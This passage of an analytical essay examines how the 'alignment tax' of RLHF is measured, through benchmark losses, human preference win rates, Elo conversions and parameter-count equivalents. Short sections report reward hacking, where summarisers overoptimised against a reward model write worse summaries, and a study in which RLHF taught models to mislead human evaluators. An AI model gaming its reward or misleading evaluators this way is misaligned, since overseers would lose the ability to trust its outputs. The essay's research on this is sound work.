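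With the pretraining term, zero-shot scores on SQuADv2 fell by 6.5, 11.4 and 4.5 points, in order of increasing model size. The term greatly reduced the loss for the largest model but had no effect for the smaller ones. On DROP, the losses still grew with model size, from 3.0 to 9.3 to 12.3 points.

Two other teams used RLHF in 2022 and found no such growth. At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues averaged seven benchmarks and found that RLHF lowered the scores of their smaller models, while their 13 and 52 billion parameter models improved on zero-shot tests and scored about the same on few-shot ones. They warned that studying only small models could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones. But they also noted that they had collected their human feedback with 52 billion parameter models, which may have favoured models of that size. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*,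 by Glaese, McAleese and colleagues at DeepMind, describes Sparrow, an assistant trained from the 70 billion parameter model Chinchilla. It reports a negligible tax on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with about 14,000 questions on many subjects, and none on TruthfulQA. The team turned off Sparrow's web search for the test because a search would have returned many of the exam questions word for word.

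The choice of tests may explain much of the disagreement. Both of Sparrow's tests and most of Anthropic's were multiple choice, so models could not lose marks for long answers. Bai and colleagues' large models improved on every benchmark except TriviaQA, where a model has to write the answer itself. They expected rigid formats to cause trouble, because reinforcement learning narrows the range of what a model is likely to write, and that range may exclude every acceptable answer.

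The baselines also differed. Glaese and colleagues compared Sparrow with a version of Chinchilla already prompted for polite, accurate conversation, and put the exam questions into the same conversational format for both. This is a fair way to isolate the effect of training, but it doesn't measure any alignment tax from the prompt itself, which would have lowered both scores.

The losses under plain PPO appeared on reading comprehension and translation tests, which neither team ran, so neither result contradicts them. The two results do make it unlikely that RLHF generally damages large models.

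### A lighter form of fine-tuning

The amount of training probably matters, as does the size of the model. In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, Solaiman and Dennison (2021) used a much lighter intervention on GPT-3. They chose positions on sensitive topics such as violence, health and injustice, and fine-tuned the model on 80 questions with answers that followed those positions. Raters found that the resulting model's answers matched the positions better than the original's did.

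Solaiman and Dennison tested for lost capability under the name "capability integrity". They ran 18 tests on the 175-billion-parameter model before and after fine-tuning, because they expected damage to be easiest to spot in the most capable model. Scores fell on 11 tests, rose on 6 and stayed the same on 1. The biggest loss was 2.1 points, on six-digit addition, and the average loss was about a third of a point.

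This is good evidence that a small amount of values-targeted training need not lower benchmark scores much, but the tests covered a narrow range. Thirteen of the 18 tests were arithmetic, and none was a standard reading comprehension or translation benchmark. Only two, Lambada and HellaSwag, also appear in other early measurements. The Lambada score fell from 84.25 to 83.5, and the HellaSwag score rose from 79.2 to 79.5.

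They also did not run the 18 capability tests on their control model, which they had trained for the behaviour tests on about 100 extracts from books and Wikipedia, chosen without regard to any position. Doing so could have shown how much of the changes came from the values and how much came from fine-tuning on any small set of good text.

### The same subtraction in 2026

Researchers still measure the tax by subtraction. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define it as a model's score on a set of general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards. They attribute part of the tax to updates that make the model safer but disturb parameters it needs for other things. The other causes they list include badly calibrated refusals and the sensitivity of the benchmarks.

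Sun and colleagues started from Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose developers had already trained them to follow instructions, rather than from base models. The difference between the before and after scores therefore measures the performance lost in an additional round of safety training, and excludes any loss from the earlier training.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports a "safety tax" of 2 to 4 points in average benchmark score from a method that changes the pretraining data. Since this leaves no earlier version of the model to use as a baseline, the paper compares models trained with and without the extra data. The baseline had an advantage because the developers of the standard data had tuned that data on several of the same benchmarks. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) compares 120 pairs of base and aligned models on how well they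 predict people's choices in strategic games. It uses the probability that a model gives to each choice, which avoids having to score written answers.

*Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (Kim, Lian and colleagues, 2026) also uses the before-and-after difference, but first averages the scores over all its general benchmarks. Applying this method to the five benchmarks in the InstructGPT table, ignoring their different units, gives a tax for the largest PPO-ptx model of about 0.1 points with worked examples and 3.9 without. DROP accounts for more than half of the 3.9 points. The average with worked examples hides a 3-point loss on translation, which a gain on HellaSwag nearly cancels out.

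## Human preference win rates

People comparing answers side by side usually preferred those of the aligned models, so the alignment tax was negative by this measure. The size of the advantage depended on the baseline. For example, giving GPT-3 a well-chosen prompt cut InstructGPT's lead over it by about half.

### From paired answers to an Elo score

A win rate is the percentage of prompts for which people prefer one model's answer to another's. A rate of 50 percent means raters have no overall preference. If the aligned model wins 85 percent of the comparisons and the baseline wins 15, the tax is 15 − 85, or −70 percentage points.

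Ouyang and colleagues took their test prompts from customers whose requests they had kept out of training. The contractors who judged the answers had not written the requests, so they had to guess what each customer wanted. The team asked contractors to put helpfulness first when labeling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. To save money, the team usually had only one contractor label each comparison.

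Askell and colleagues had contractors hold conversations about any text-based task they liked. Two models replied at each turn, and the contractor chose the more helpful and honest reply. The team randomised the order of the replies and slowed the faster model to match the slower one, because speed could have revealed which model was which.

With several models, it is convenient to turn the win rates into Elo scores, which come from chess. If p is the chance that model A beats model B, A's lead in Elo points is

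d = 400 log₁₀( p / (1 − p) )

and, going the other way,

p = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 100 points means a win rate of 64 percent, and a lead of 400 points means a win rate of 91 percent, or odds of ten to one. The number 400 is a convention and doesn't affect the order of the models. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) uses the same scale to rank 116 chatbots on Compar:IA, a French government website where visitors vote between two anonymous answers.

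Elo points show differences that percentages compress. A rise in win rate from 50 to 60 percent equals 70 points, while a rise from 85 to 95 percent equals 210. Using Elo requires the extra assumption that one number describes each model's strength. If model A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A should lead C by 200 and beat it 76 percent of the time. Real preferences don't have to add up this way, and they did not for InstructGPT.

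### Summaries of Reddit posts

Stiennon and colleagues used preference ratings both to train their models and to test them. They collected Reddit posts and the posters' own summaries, keeping only posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. This left 123,169 posts, about two-thirds of them about relationships. Raters made 64,832 comparisons between pairs of summaries. The team trained reward models on these comparisons, then used PPO to train summarisers of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, with the KL penalty's β set to 0.05.

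Raters first wrote down what they understood from each summary without seeing the post, which exposed ambiguities that a reader of the post might miss. They then gave their preference on a nine-point confidence scale. The instructions listed six qualities in rough order of importance, from how well the summary represented the post to whether it matched the post's style. The researchers answered raters' questions in a shared chat room and dismissed the worst performers.

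People often disagreed about which output was better. In one set of comparisons, raters agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73 percent of the time. Random choices would have given 50 percent. In another set, taking the majority view of three raters raised agreement with researchers from 72 to 77 percent, but the team usually collected one opinion per comparison so that it could gather more comparisons.

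Raters preferred the 6.7 billion parameter RLHF model's summaries to those written by the original posters about 70 percent of the time. When raters scored each summary on its own, they gave the top score to 45 percent of the RLHF model's summaries, 20 percent of the same-sized SFT model's, and 23 percent of the posters'.

Some of this preference probably came from the greater length of the RLHF models' summaries. To correct for this, the team fitted a model of the raters' choices:

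log-odds(A preferred to B) = s_A − s_B + b log( length_A / length_B )

Here s is a score for each source of summaries and b is the effect of length. Setting the two lengths equal makes the last term zero, which gives an estimate of the preference between summaries of the same length. With this adjustment, the preference for the 6.7 billion parameter model's summaries over the posters' fell from about 70 percent to about 65 percent, equivalent to a drop in the model's Elo lead from roughly 147 points to 108.

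This correction may remove too much, because a longer summary can include more of the post, and coverage was the quality on which the RLHF models improved most. But there is also evidence that the reward model undervalued shorter summaries, so that training against it pushed length further than people wanted. The team had people improve existing summaries and then checked whether the reward model scored the improved versions higher. When the improved version was shorter, the 6.7 billion parameter reward model preferred it less than two-thirds of the time, while human raters preferred it about three-quarters of the time.

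A win rate against human-written text also depends on how good that text is. The team tested its models on news articles, where the reference summaries came from highlights on the news sites. Raters preferred the first three sentences of an article to its reference summary. In 20 cases where this preference was strong, the researchers found that 13 of the references left out a key point and 10 contained information that was not in the article. A summary can thus beat the reference without being good, and the comparison with the SFT model is more informative.

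### The missing baseline

The comparison with the SFT model was not entirely fair either. The SFT model had learned from what Reddit users had written, while the RLHF models had also learned from thousands of hours of careful judgments by paid workers. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that a fair test would have used a similar amount of labour to produce high-quality demonstrations and fine-tuned a model on those, but they left it out because it was too expensive.

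Without that baseline, their results cannot separate the benefit of RLHF from the benefit of careful human work. A developer who had spent the same money on excellent summaries might have closed part of the gap, or all of it. (The SFT models also had a small accidental handicap. The team trained them at lower numerical precision, which it estimates cost them less than a 20 percent increase in model size would have gained.)

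Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, came closer to making the missing comparison. They fixed the total number of training examples and varied the share that were demonstrations; the rest were preference comparisons. Their main models had 7 and 8 billion parameters, and they used direct preference optimization, which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. Demonstrations alone worked best below 1,000 examples. With more examples, it was better to use mostly comparisons. On several tasks, including Reddit summaries, training on 5,000 examples, a quarter of them demonstrations, did as well as training on 20,000 examples, three-quarters of them demonstrations.

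This makes it less likely that Stiennon and colleagues' gains came only from the amount of labour. It doesn't rule this out, because the demonstrations for the summary task were again the Reddit posters' own summaries. The main analysis also counted a demonstration and a comparison as equal work, although writing a good summary generally takes longer than choosing between two.

### When the reward rises and preference falls

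Stiennon and colleagues also tested the effect of optimising too strongly for the reward model's score. They trained several summarisers against an earlier reward model, with progressively weaker KL penalties, and asked raters to compare each one's summaries with the posters' own.

With light training, raters liked the summaries more, as the reward model predicted. With further training, the predicted preference kept rising, but the raters' actual preference levelled off and then fell. Eventually, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference.

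A simple way to see why is to split the reward model's score into two parts:

r = q + e

where q is what raters would really think of the summary and e is the reward model's error. Training looks for summaries with a high r. At first the easiest way to raise r is to write better summaries, which raises q. Once those improvements run out, the remaining gains come from summaries whose e is large, such as ones with odd features that the reward model happens to overrate. If these features make a summary worse, q falls while r rises.

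The two final summarisers stayed fairly close to the SFT model, with KL divergences from it of 18 and 14. The team also published samples from an overtrained summariser with a divergence of 250. Its summaries were long, odd and poor, though they still gave the rough gist of the post.

So the reward model's score is an unreliable measure of an alignment tax. The overtrained models would have had the largest alignment bonus by that score alone, and only new human ratings showed the decline in quality. Human ratings are also an imperfect measure of quality, and a model could in principle learn to exploit the raters' mistakes in the same way.

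### InstructGPT against stronger baselines

Ouyang and colleagues compared the largest InstructGPT model with several other 175-billion-parameter models. The table gives its win rate against each one and the corresponding Elo lead.

| Opponent | Training after GPT-3 | InstructGPT's win rate | Elo lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | None | 85 ± 3% | 301 |
| T0 version | About 1 million examples from public task collections | 79 ± 4% | 230 |
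| FLAN version | About 1 million examples from public task collections | 78 ± 4% | 220 |
| SFT model | Contractors' answers to prompts | 73.4 ± 2% | 176 |
| GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt | None | 71 ± 4% | 156 |

FLAN and T0 are collections of existing language tasks, such as question answering and classification, with each task rewritten as an instruction. Fine-tuning on them is a useful baseline because a developer could use it to make a model follow instructions without collecting human preferences. InstructGPT still won nearly four-fifths of its comparisons with models fine-tuned this way. Ouyang and colleagues think this is partly because such collections, like the benchmarks, contain little of the open-ended writing that customers mostly wanted.

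Prompting took fewer resources and worked at least as well. Adding the few-shot prompt cut InstructGPT's lead from 301 points to 156, or by about 48 percent. The prompt was the best of only four candidates, so a longer search might have found one that cut the lead further. But if both win rates were at the ends of their error ranges, the reduction could have been as small as 27 percent or as large as 64 percent.

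Subtracting Elo scores also introduces error. The FLAN version won 29.8 percent of its comparisons with the SFT model, and the T0 version won 26.8 percent. Combined with InstructGPT's 73.4 percent win rate against the same SFT model, these rates predict that InstructGPT would beat the FLAN version 87 percent of the time and the T0 version 88 percent. In direct comparisons, it won 78 and 79 percent. Both predictions were too high by more than 100 Elo points, so the prompt's effect can fairly be described as "about half," but not more precisely.

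The test prompts may have helped InstructGPT. They came from customers using an earlier InstructGPT model, and such customers tend to type plain instructions, which suit InstructGPT better than GPT-3. The team repeated the comparison with prompts that customers had written for GPT-3 to check this. The results did not change much, although the larger PPO-ptx models did slightly worse.

InstructGPT was trained on the preferences of the people who judged it, which could also have biased the results. The team therefore hired new raters who had produced none of the training data, and these raters preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the original ones. The team also divided its original raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The reward models predicted the remaining group's choices 69.6 percent of the time, compared with 72.4 percent for the raters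 they were trained on. InstructGPT was evidently not just fitted to the quirks of a few individuals. But the new raters came from the same agencies as the original ones, so they may have shared some of their tastes.

### When raters cannot tell two models apart

Askell and colleagues used win rates to compare models of different sizes, all given the same HHH prompt. Contractors made about 6,000 comparisons. The scores rose steadily from 197 million to 13 billion parameters. Adding up the published win rates between neighbouring models gives about 300 Elo points over three steps in size, or about 100 per step.

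Increasing model size from 13 to 52 billion parameters added only about 35 Elo points. The larger model won 55 percent of their direct comparisons, below the roughly 64 percent expected from the earlier trend. Gains also levelled off in comparisons with smaller models. The two largest models each won 66 percent of the time against the 2.7 billion parameter model. Against the smallest model, the 13 billion parameter model won 87 percent of the time and the 52 billion parameter model won 84 percent.

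Askell and colleagues did not believe that the two largest models were equally capable, and they attributed the apparent equality to the ratings. Their contractors worked through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, with only simple instructions and an incentive to finish quickly. Small models make mistakes that anyone can see, but telling two good answers apart may take knowledge or careful checking.

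A small calculation shows that this explanation is plausible. Suppose the 52 billion parameter model really gave the better answer 64 percent of the time, but raters recognised the better answer in only 68 percent of cases. They would then choose the larger model with probability

0.64 × 0.68 + 0.36 × 0.32 = 0.55

which matches what the team observed. But the same 55 percent would appear if the raters were perfect and the larger model was only slightly better in this kind of conversation. More skilled raters could have settled it, and the team did not report such a test.

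If raters struggled to tell better responses from worse ones, win rates could miss an alignment tax. If a 52 billion parameter model had lost enough ability to perform like a 13 billion parameter model, the win rate would have moved by only about 5 points.

The study also had no comparison with a fully unprompted model, which would have been the most relevant to the tax, because such a model would probably not have kept to the conversation format or marked where its replies ended. The weakest prompt in the study had one sample conversation, compared with 14 in the full prompt. Models with this short prompt won 44 percent of comparisons against the full prompt at 13 billion parameters and 47 percent at 52 billion, deficits of about 42 and 21 Elo points. These data support the conclusion that people slightly prefer a long prompt to a short one, which is weaker than the finding listed by Askell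 and colleagues that people significantly prefer prompted models.

### What a win rate adds together

A rater gives one vote for the whole answer, and that vote may reflect the model's ability, how well the prompt brings it out, how the answer reads, and whether the model tried to do what the user wanted. InstructGPT probably improved in several of these ways at once.

A good part of InstructGPT's lead over GPT-3 must come from drawing out abilities GPT-3 already had, because a prompt closed about half the gap without adding any new ability. Some of the lead reflects better behaviour. On tasks such as summarising, where an answer should use only the text provided, InstructGPT made up information 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3.

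Win rates also depend on style and on the raters' instructions. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to reward humility, and they suspect that this taught InstructGPT to hedge. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed several possibilities. Most users would want to hear that the pumpkin explodes, but a rater following the instructions might well have preferred the hedged answer.

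Raters give one overall preference between two responses, so a large gain in one respect can hide a loss in another. In the InstructGPT experiments, raters showed little preference between plain PPO and PPO-ptx, and the win rates therefore barely reflected the large benchmark losses under plain PPO.

The mix of prompts explains how this can happen. Only 2.6 percent of the customer prompts used to train the reward model asked questions about a supplied text, as SQuADv2 and DROP do. Suppose the test prompts had the same mix and InstructGPT normally won 85 percent of comparisons. If training had ruined its reading comprehension so badly that it lost every comparison on these prompts, its overall win rate would have dropped by about 2.2 points, less than the 3-point margin of error.

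One reply is that the win rate should ignore such losses because adoption depends on what people like and need. If customers rarely ask for reading comprehension, a loss there will drive few of them away, and a model they prefer 85 percent of the time has a clear commercial advantage.

This reply is mostly right about adoption, but it works less well for customers with particular needs. A company that uses a model only to translate documents will judge it on translation, even if other customers like its stories. The raters were also not the customers, and a customer who uses a model for months may find errors that a rater misses in a few minutes.

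### How closely preference follows correctness

People don't reliably prefer correct answers, which makes win rates weaker evidence of ability. Recent studies suggest that votes rank models reasonably well when the models differ a lot, but are much less reliable for judging single answers.

Zilinskas and colleagues compared the Compar:IA ranking, based on about 127,000 votes, with benchmark results using rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings have the same order and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and 0.75 with GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. It was lower with some other benchmarks, such as LiveBench (0.42), though fewer models appeared in both rankings.

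Formatting was also associated with winning. When an answer had more bold text than its rival by one standard deviation of the difference between answers, its odds of winning were 19 percent higher, after controlling for which model wrote each answer and for other formatting. In an otherwise even match, that raises the win rate from 50 to about 54 percent, or 30 Elo points. Controlling for length and language as well reduced the increase in odds to 11 percent. Formatting mattered less in conversations of several turns.

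Zilinskas and colleagues point out that adjusting win rates for formatting may remove some real quality, because better models may also organise their answers better. The same doubt applies to Stiennon and colleagues' correction for length. Adjusting for style can change a ranking a great deal. In July 2026, it moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first on the website's live ranking. But in the research ranking, adjusting for formatting slightly lowered the correlations with the benchmarks, the Epoch index and GPQA Diamond, by amounts that could be due to chance.

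The correlation of about 0.7 was calculated across dozens of models, from small open ones to the leading commercial ones. Measuring an alignment tax requires comparing two versions of the same model, which may differ much less, so voters might not notice a modest loss.

People judging single answers can respond to signs of reliability without checking them. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes on answers from chatbots that search the web. They used a language model to check whether the cited pages supported the claims in 800 conversations. In their model of the votes, citations that supported a claim were associated with winning (coefficient 0.285), and irrelevant citations were associated with it almost as strongly (0.273). These correlations do not prove that the citations won the votes, but they suggest that many users did not open the links.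 Three experts who judged 100 of the comparisons agreed with the users 68 percent of the time, excluding ties.

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports a much smaller check of 50 cases. Only 12 responses made factual claims, and 9 of those contained an error. Users did not always notice the errors, and in two cases the user chose the option with the most mistakes. One user who knew a lot about Italian comics noticed that a model had made things up.

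Knowledgeable raters seem to do better. *SciArena* (2025) describes a platform where members of the scientific community compare answers to questions about research. Reviewers checked 133 of these votes and found 98 clearly reasonable, 23 acceptable but debatable, and 12 (9 percent) wrong. This error rate is encouraging, although a vote can be reasonable even if the chosen answer is not factually correct.

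*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) is the most relevant study for the alignment tax because it compares models before and after RLHF. The training raised human approval but did not necessarily make the answers more correct. It also led evaluators to make more errors overall and to accept wrong answers as right substantially more often. Models trained with a better reward misled people far less and gave more correct answers. With the flawed reward, a win rate would have shown an alignment bonus even where the answers had become no more accurate.

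## Comparisons by parameter count

In both of OpenAI's papers, people preferred a small model trained on human feedback to a much larger one trained without it. A 1.3 billion parameter summariser beat a supervised model ten times its size, and a 1.3 billion parameter InstructGPT beat the 175 billion parameter GPT-3. On some benchmarks, though, the same kind of training lowered scores as much as a large cut in model size would.

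### What equal size holds fixed

Parameter count was a convenient measure of scale in 2020 because models within one family differed in little else. OpenAI trained all eight sizes of GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced the model. The computing power needed for training is roughly

C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. With D fixed, a model ten times larger takes ten times the computing power to train. It also takes about ten times as much to generate each token, so one ratio describes both costs.

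An aligned model and a base model of the same size and family share an architecture and original training, and they use the same compute per token. They can differ in fine-tuning data, human labels, extra training and prompt length. The HHH prompt, for example, is about 6,700 tokens long. If a request and its answer total 300 tokens, the prompted model processes about 23 times as many tokens as the plain one, unless the developer stores the computation for the prompt and reuses it.

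The prompt can also affect a model's score more than its size does. On SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, the 6.7 billion parameter GPT-3 averaged 63.6 with 32 worked examples in the prompt, while the 175 billion parameter model averaged 58.2 with none.

More human comparisons can also partly substitute for a larger model. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the number of comparisons raised their reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percent, while doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8 percent. At those rates, matching one doubling in size takes roughly three times as many comparisons.

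A model's parameter count depends on whether it includes the embedding parameters, which turn each token into numbers the model can process. Askell and colleagues left them out. With their vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, including them would add about 34 million parameters to the "13 million" parameter model but increase the largest model's count by only about 1 percent.

### The small summariser

Raters preferred the 1.3 billion parameter RLHF model's summaries to the Reddit posters' own summaries 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for the 13 billion parameter SFT model. The gap is about 127 Elo points, which predicts that raters would have preferred the smaller model's summaries 67 percent of the time if they had compared the two models directly.

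Stiennon and colleagues used reward models of the same size as the summarisers they trained, so the small model had no help from a larger one. But the large SFT model had learned a different task, to imitate the posters. A perfect imitator of any size would win half its comparisons with the posters. This is not a strict limit, because the team had its models pick the most likely token at each step, which can make an imitator somewhat better than its examples. Still, there may be no size at which an SFT model trained on those summaries would match the small model's 61 percent. The result is good evidence that the training target mattered more than a tenfold difference in size, but it doesn't mean that feedback gave the small model the abilities of a large one.

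The advantage seemed to carry over to news articles, though the team had trained neither model on them. Raters gave the 1.3 billion parameter RLHF model an average of 4.86 out of 7 and a 6.7 billion parameter SFT model 4.41. Length complicates this comparison as well, since the RLHF model's summaries averaged 166 characters and the SFT model's 127. Among the RLHF model's summaries, ratings rose by 1.28 points per extra 100 characters, so the 39-character difference could account for the whole gap. Among the SFT model's summaries, ratings rose by only 0.38 points per extra 100 characters, which would account for a third of the gap.

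### The small InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues report that raters preferred the 1.3 billion parameter InstructGPT to the 175 billion parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had a few-shot prompt. Their chart compares the two indirectly, through each model's win rate against the 175 billion parameter SFT model, so it shows which one raters preferred more clearly than by how much.

The benchmark scores show how little of this preference came from the abilities that a larger model has. These are the few-shot scores:

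| Benchmark | GPT-3, 1.3 billion | InstructGPT, 1.3 billion | GPT-3, 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (% correct) | 55.0 | 55.9 | 79.1 |
| SQuADv2 (F1) | 58.9 | 58.3 | 69.8 |
| DROP (F1) | 25.4 | 23.9 | 35.3 |
| QuAC (F1) | 36.0 | 39.4 | 45.4 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 31.4 | 27.7 | 39.9 |

The small InstructGPT scored within 4 points of the small GPT-3 on every test, and between 6 and 23 points below the large one. By these measures, it still performed like a 1.3 billion parameter model. It was better at attempting the task the customer had set, which the large GPT-3 often failed to do without a good prompt.

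*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) estimated from the same chart that prompting GPT-3 improved its ratings more than making it 130 times larger. Elicitation alone can therefore produce a hundredfold ratio on this measure. However, the small InstructGPT also beat the prompted GPT-3, so its training improved ratings more than the prompt did.

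The 1.3 billion parameter InstructGPT was also trained with the same 6 billion parameter reward model as the larger versions, a model nearly five times its size. Customers never run the reward model, so it doesn't add to the computation needed for an answer, but the parameter count of the small InstructGPT understates the resources used to train it.

The result still matters to a developer deciding what to do next. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that RLHF made models more helpful to users "more so than a 100x model size increase", at least on their customers' tasks. A model that customers prefer to a larger one, at less than 1 percent of the cost per token, has a large negative alignment tax in that market.

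### When size hardly helps

Davidson and colleagues later expressed InstructGPT's improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have to multiply an unimproved model's training compute to get the same performance. They estimated a gain of more than 3,900 for following instructions by multiplying a gain of more than 30 from SFT (over a prompted GPT-3) by a gain of more than 130 from RLHF (over SFT).

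They call this figure overly optimistic because the reinforcement learning directly optimised for human preference. I also doubt it because multiplying the two factors implies that the 1.3 billion parameter InstructGPT would match a prompted GPT-3 of about 5 trillion parameters, which nobody had built, and because a footnote to the same estimate multiplies 4 by 130 and gets 520. I would treat either number only as a sign that the gain was large.

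The estimated gain was little or none on most standard benchmarks, but more than 130 on three: TruthfulQA and the two summarisation tests. A high figure may only mean that extra training compute does not help, and this seems to be the case here. On the news summaries, GPT-3 scored 0.182 at 1.3 billion parameters, 0.197 at 6 billion and 0.196 at 175 billion. When scores change this little with size, a model that scores slightly higher looks equivalent to an enormous one.

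### Turning a benchmark loss into a model size

The same method works for losses in performance. The parameter equivalent of an aligned model is the size of the base model that would get the same score. Stiennon and colleagues had already used the idea in passing, to express how much their SFT models lost from lower numerical precision.

Ouyang and colleagues did not convert their benchmark scores in this way, so the figures below are a new calculation from their published results. It assumes that GPT-3's score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of its size between two known models. If those models have sizes N₁ and N₂ and scores S₁ and S₂, a score of S corresponds to

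N = N₁ × (N₂ / N₁)^f, where f = (S − S₁) / (S₂ − S₁)

On few-shot DROP, GPT-3 scored 30.08 at 6 billion parameters and 35.27 at 175 billion. The largest InstructGPT, also with 175 billion parameters, scored 33.34, which is 0.63 of the way from the lower score to the higher (3.26 / 5.19). The two GPT-3 models differ in size by a factor of 29.2, so interpolation on a logarithmic scale gives about 50 billion parameters (6 billion × 29.2^0.63) for a GPT-3 model with InstructGPT's score. By this measure, training reduced InstructGPT's performance on DROP to that of a GPT-3 model about 3.5 times smaller.

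On French-to-English translation, the two GPT-3 models scored 35.49 and 39.93, and InstructGPT scored 36.76, which is 29% of the way from the lower score to the higher (f = 0.29). That makes it equivalent to a GPT-3 model with about 16 billion parameters, roughly one-eleventh of its actual size.

The table gives the results for all five benchmarks. "No loss" means InstructGPT scored at least as high as the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

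| Benchmark | Equivalent GPT-3, few-shot | Equivalent GPT-3, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | No loss | 12 billion |
| DROP | 50 billion | Below 1.3 billion |
| QuAC | No loss | 84 billion |
| French to English | 16 billion | 5 billion |
| HellaSwag | No loss | No loss |

On zero-shot DROP, InstructGPT scores 15.23, below the 17.68 of the 1.3 billion parameter GPT-3. With four sample passages in the prompt, its equivalent size rises to 50 billion parameters, so the zero-shot result can't mean that training wiped out the benefit of more than 99 percent of the model's parameters. A parameter equivalent has every fault of the score used to calculate it, including the penalty for wordy answers.

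Without the pretraining term, the biggest model scored below the 1.3 billion parameter GPT-3 on few-shot SQuADv2 and on translation.

### How far to trust two points

Interpolating between 6 and 175 billion parameters may be inaccurate, because the sizes differ by a factor of 29 and two points don't show the shape of the curve between them. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* includes scores for a 13 billion parameter GPT-3, which allow a rough check. The check is only rough because the DROP prompts had 20 worked examples rather than 4. The few-shot DROP scores were 29.7 at 6.7 billion parameters, 32.3 at 13 billion and 36.5 at 175 billion. With size on a logarithmic scale, a straight line from the first score to the last reaches 32.3 at 23 billion parameters, nearly twice the true figure.

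The check gives a similar result for translation. On Romanian to English, the scores were 34.8, 37.0 and 39.5, and the line would put the 13 billion parameter model at 31 billion. In both cases, the step from 6.7 to 13 billion parameters covers only a fifth of the distance on a logarithmic scale but brought more than a third of the improvement. A straight line therefore makes a model in the middle look larger than it is. If the curves behind InstructGPT's scores have the same shape, its equivalent size falls from 50 to about 37 billion parameters on DROP and from 16 to about 10 billion on French translation. A difference of one point on either benchmark also changes the estimated size by about a factor of two.

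A zero-shot score can correspond to more than one model size, because scores don't always rise with parameter count. On zero-shot DROP, GPT-3 scored 16.4 at 1.3 billion parameters, 19.7 at 2.7 billion, 17.0 at 6.7 billion, 24.0 at 13 billion and 23.6 at 175 billion. If sizes are interpolated between these results, a score of 18 would match three different parameter counts.

The conversion also makes the same loss look bigger in a bigger model. PPO-ptx lowered few-shot French translation scores by 3.7 points in the smallest model and 3.2 in the largest. For the largest model, that loss is equivalent to an 11-fold reduction in parameters. For the smallest, it is probably equivalent to less than a twofold reduction, judging by the Romanian scores, which fell 3.4 points between the models with 1.3 billion and 760 million parameters. The tax on translation can therefore appear to grow steeply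 with model size when measured in parameter equivalents, even though it shrank slightly in points.

These doubts affect the exact factors more than the overall pattern. On customers' prompts, the same training procedure helped more than making the model a hundred times larger. It caused no loss on few-shot SQuADv2, but on translation the loss was equivalent to making the model roughly ten times smaller. Summarizing these results in a single number requires deciding how much each task matters. The mix of customer prompts used by Ouyang and colleagues is one reasonable way to weight the tasks, but it reflects what people used a language model for in 2021, when a waiting list still limited access.

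### Parameter count as a yardstick by 2026

Parameter count has become a much poorer measure of scale since then. One reason is that newer models do more with each parameter. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measured this with a more careful version of the conversion above. They trained six small reference models on varying amounts of data and fitted a curve that predicts how well a model of any size would do. A model's effective parameter size is the size on that curve with the same performance, and its capability density is

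density = effective size / actual size

They applied this to 29 open base models, using five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. The highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. For example, MiniCPM, with 2.4 billion parameters, matched Mistral-7B about four months after Mistral-7B came out.

At that rate, a six-month gap between two models amounts to a factor of about 3.5, the same as InstructGPT's whole loss on few-shot DROP. Comparing an aligned model with a base model of equal size from another family, or from the same company half a year earlier, could therefore hide a tax of this size or make one appear where there is none. The early studies mostly avoided this problem by starting from the same pretrained models.

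The exact rate is uncertain. Xiao and colleagues note that it depends on the benchmarks and reference models. The largest reference model had only about 0.8 billion parameters, so the curve has to be extrapolated far beyond the models used to fit it.

Parameter counts are also hard to compare for sparse models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion at a time. The total is a better guide to the memory it needs, and the smaller number to the computation per token. The two counts differ by a factor of 18, which is more than the estimated loss in translation performance from InstructGPT's training when that loss is expressed as a difference in model size.

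Models also now spend widely varying amounts of computation on an answer, by reasoning at length or trying several solutions, and this was already possible in 2021. Davidson and colleagues describe an experiment by Cobbe and others on school mathematics problems, in which a 6 billion parameter model wrote 100 solutions and a second model picked the best. The pair beat a fine-tuned model of 175 billion parameters. This is a gain of more than 26-fold by parameter count, but the method took about 200 times as much computation as a single answer from the small model, so the pair used roughly seven times as much computation per problem as the large model.

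Companies have also stopped publishing the numbers for many leading models. Davidson and colleagues had to rely on outside estimates for the training compute of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

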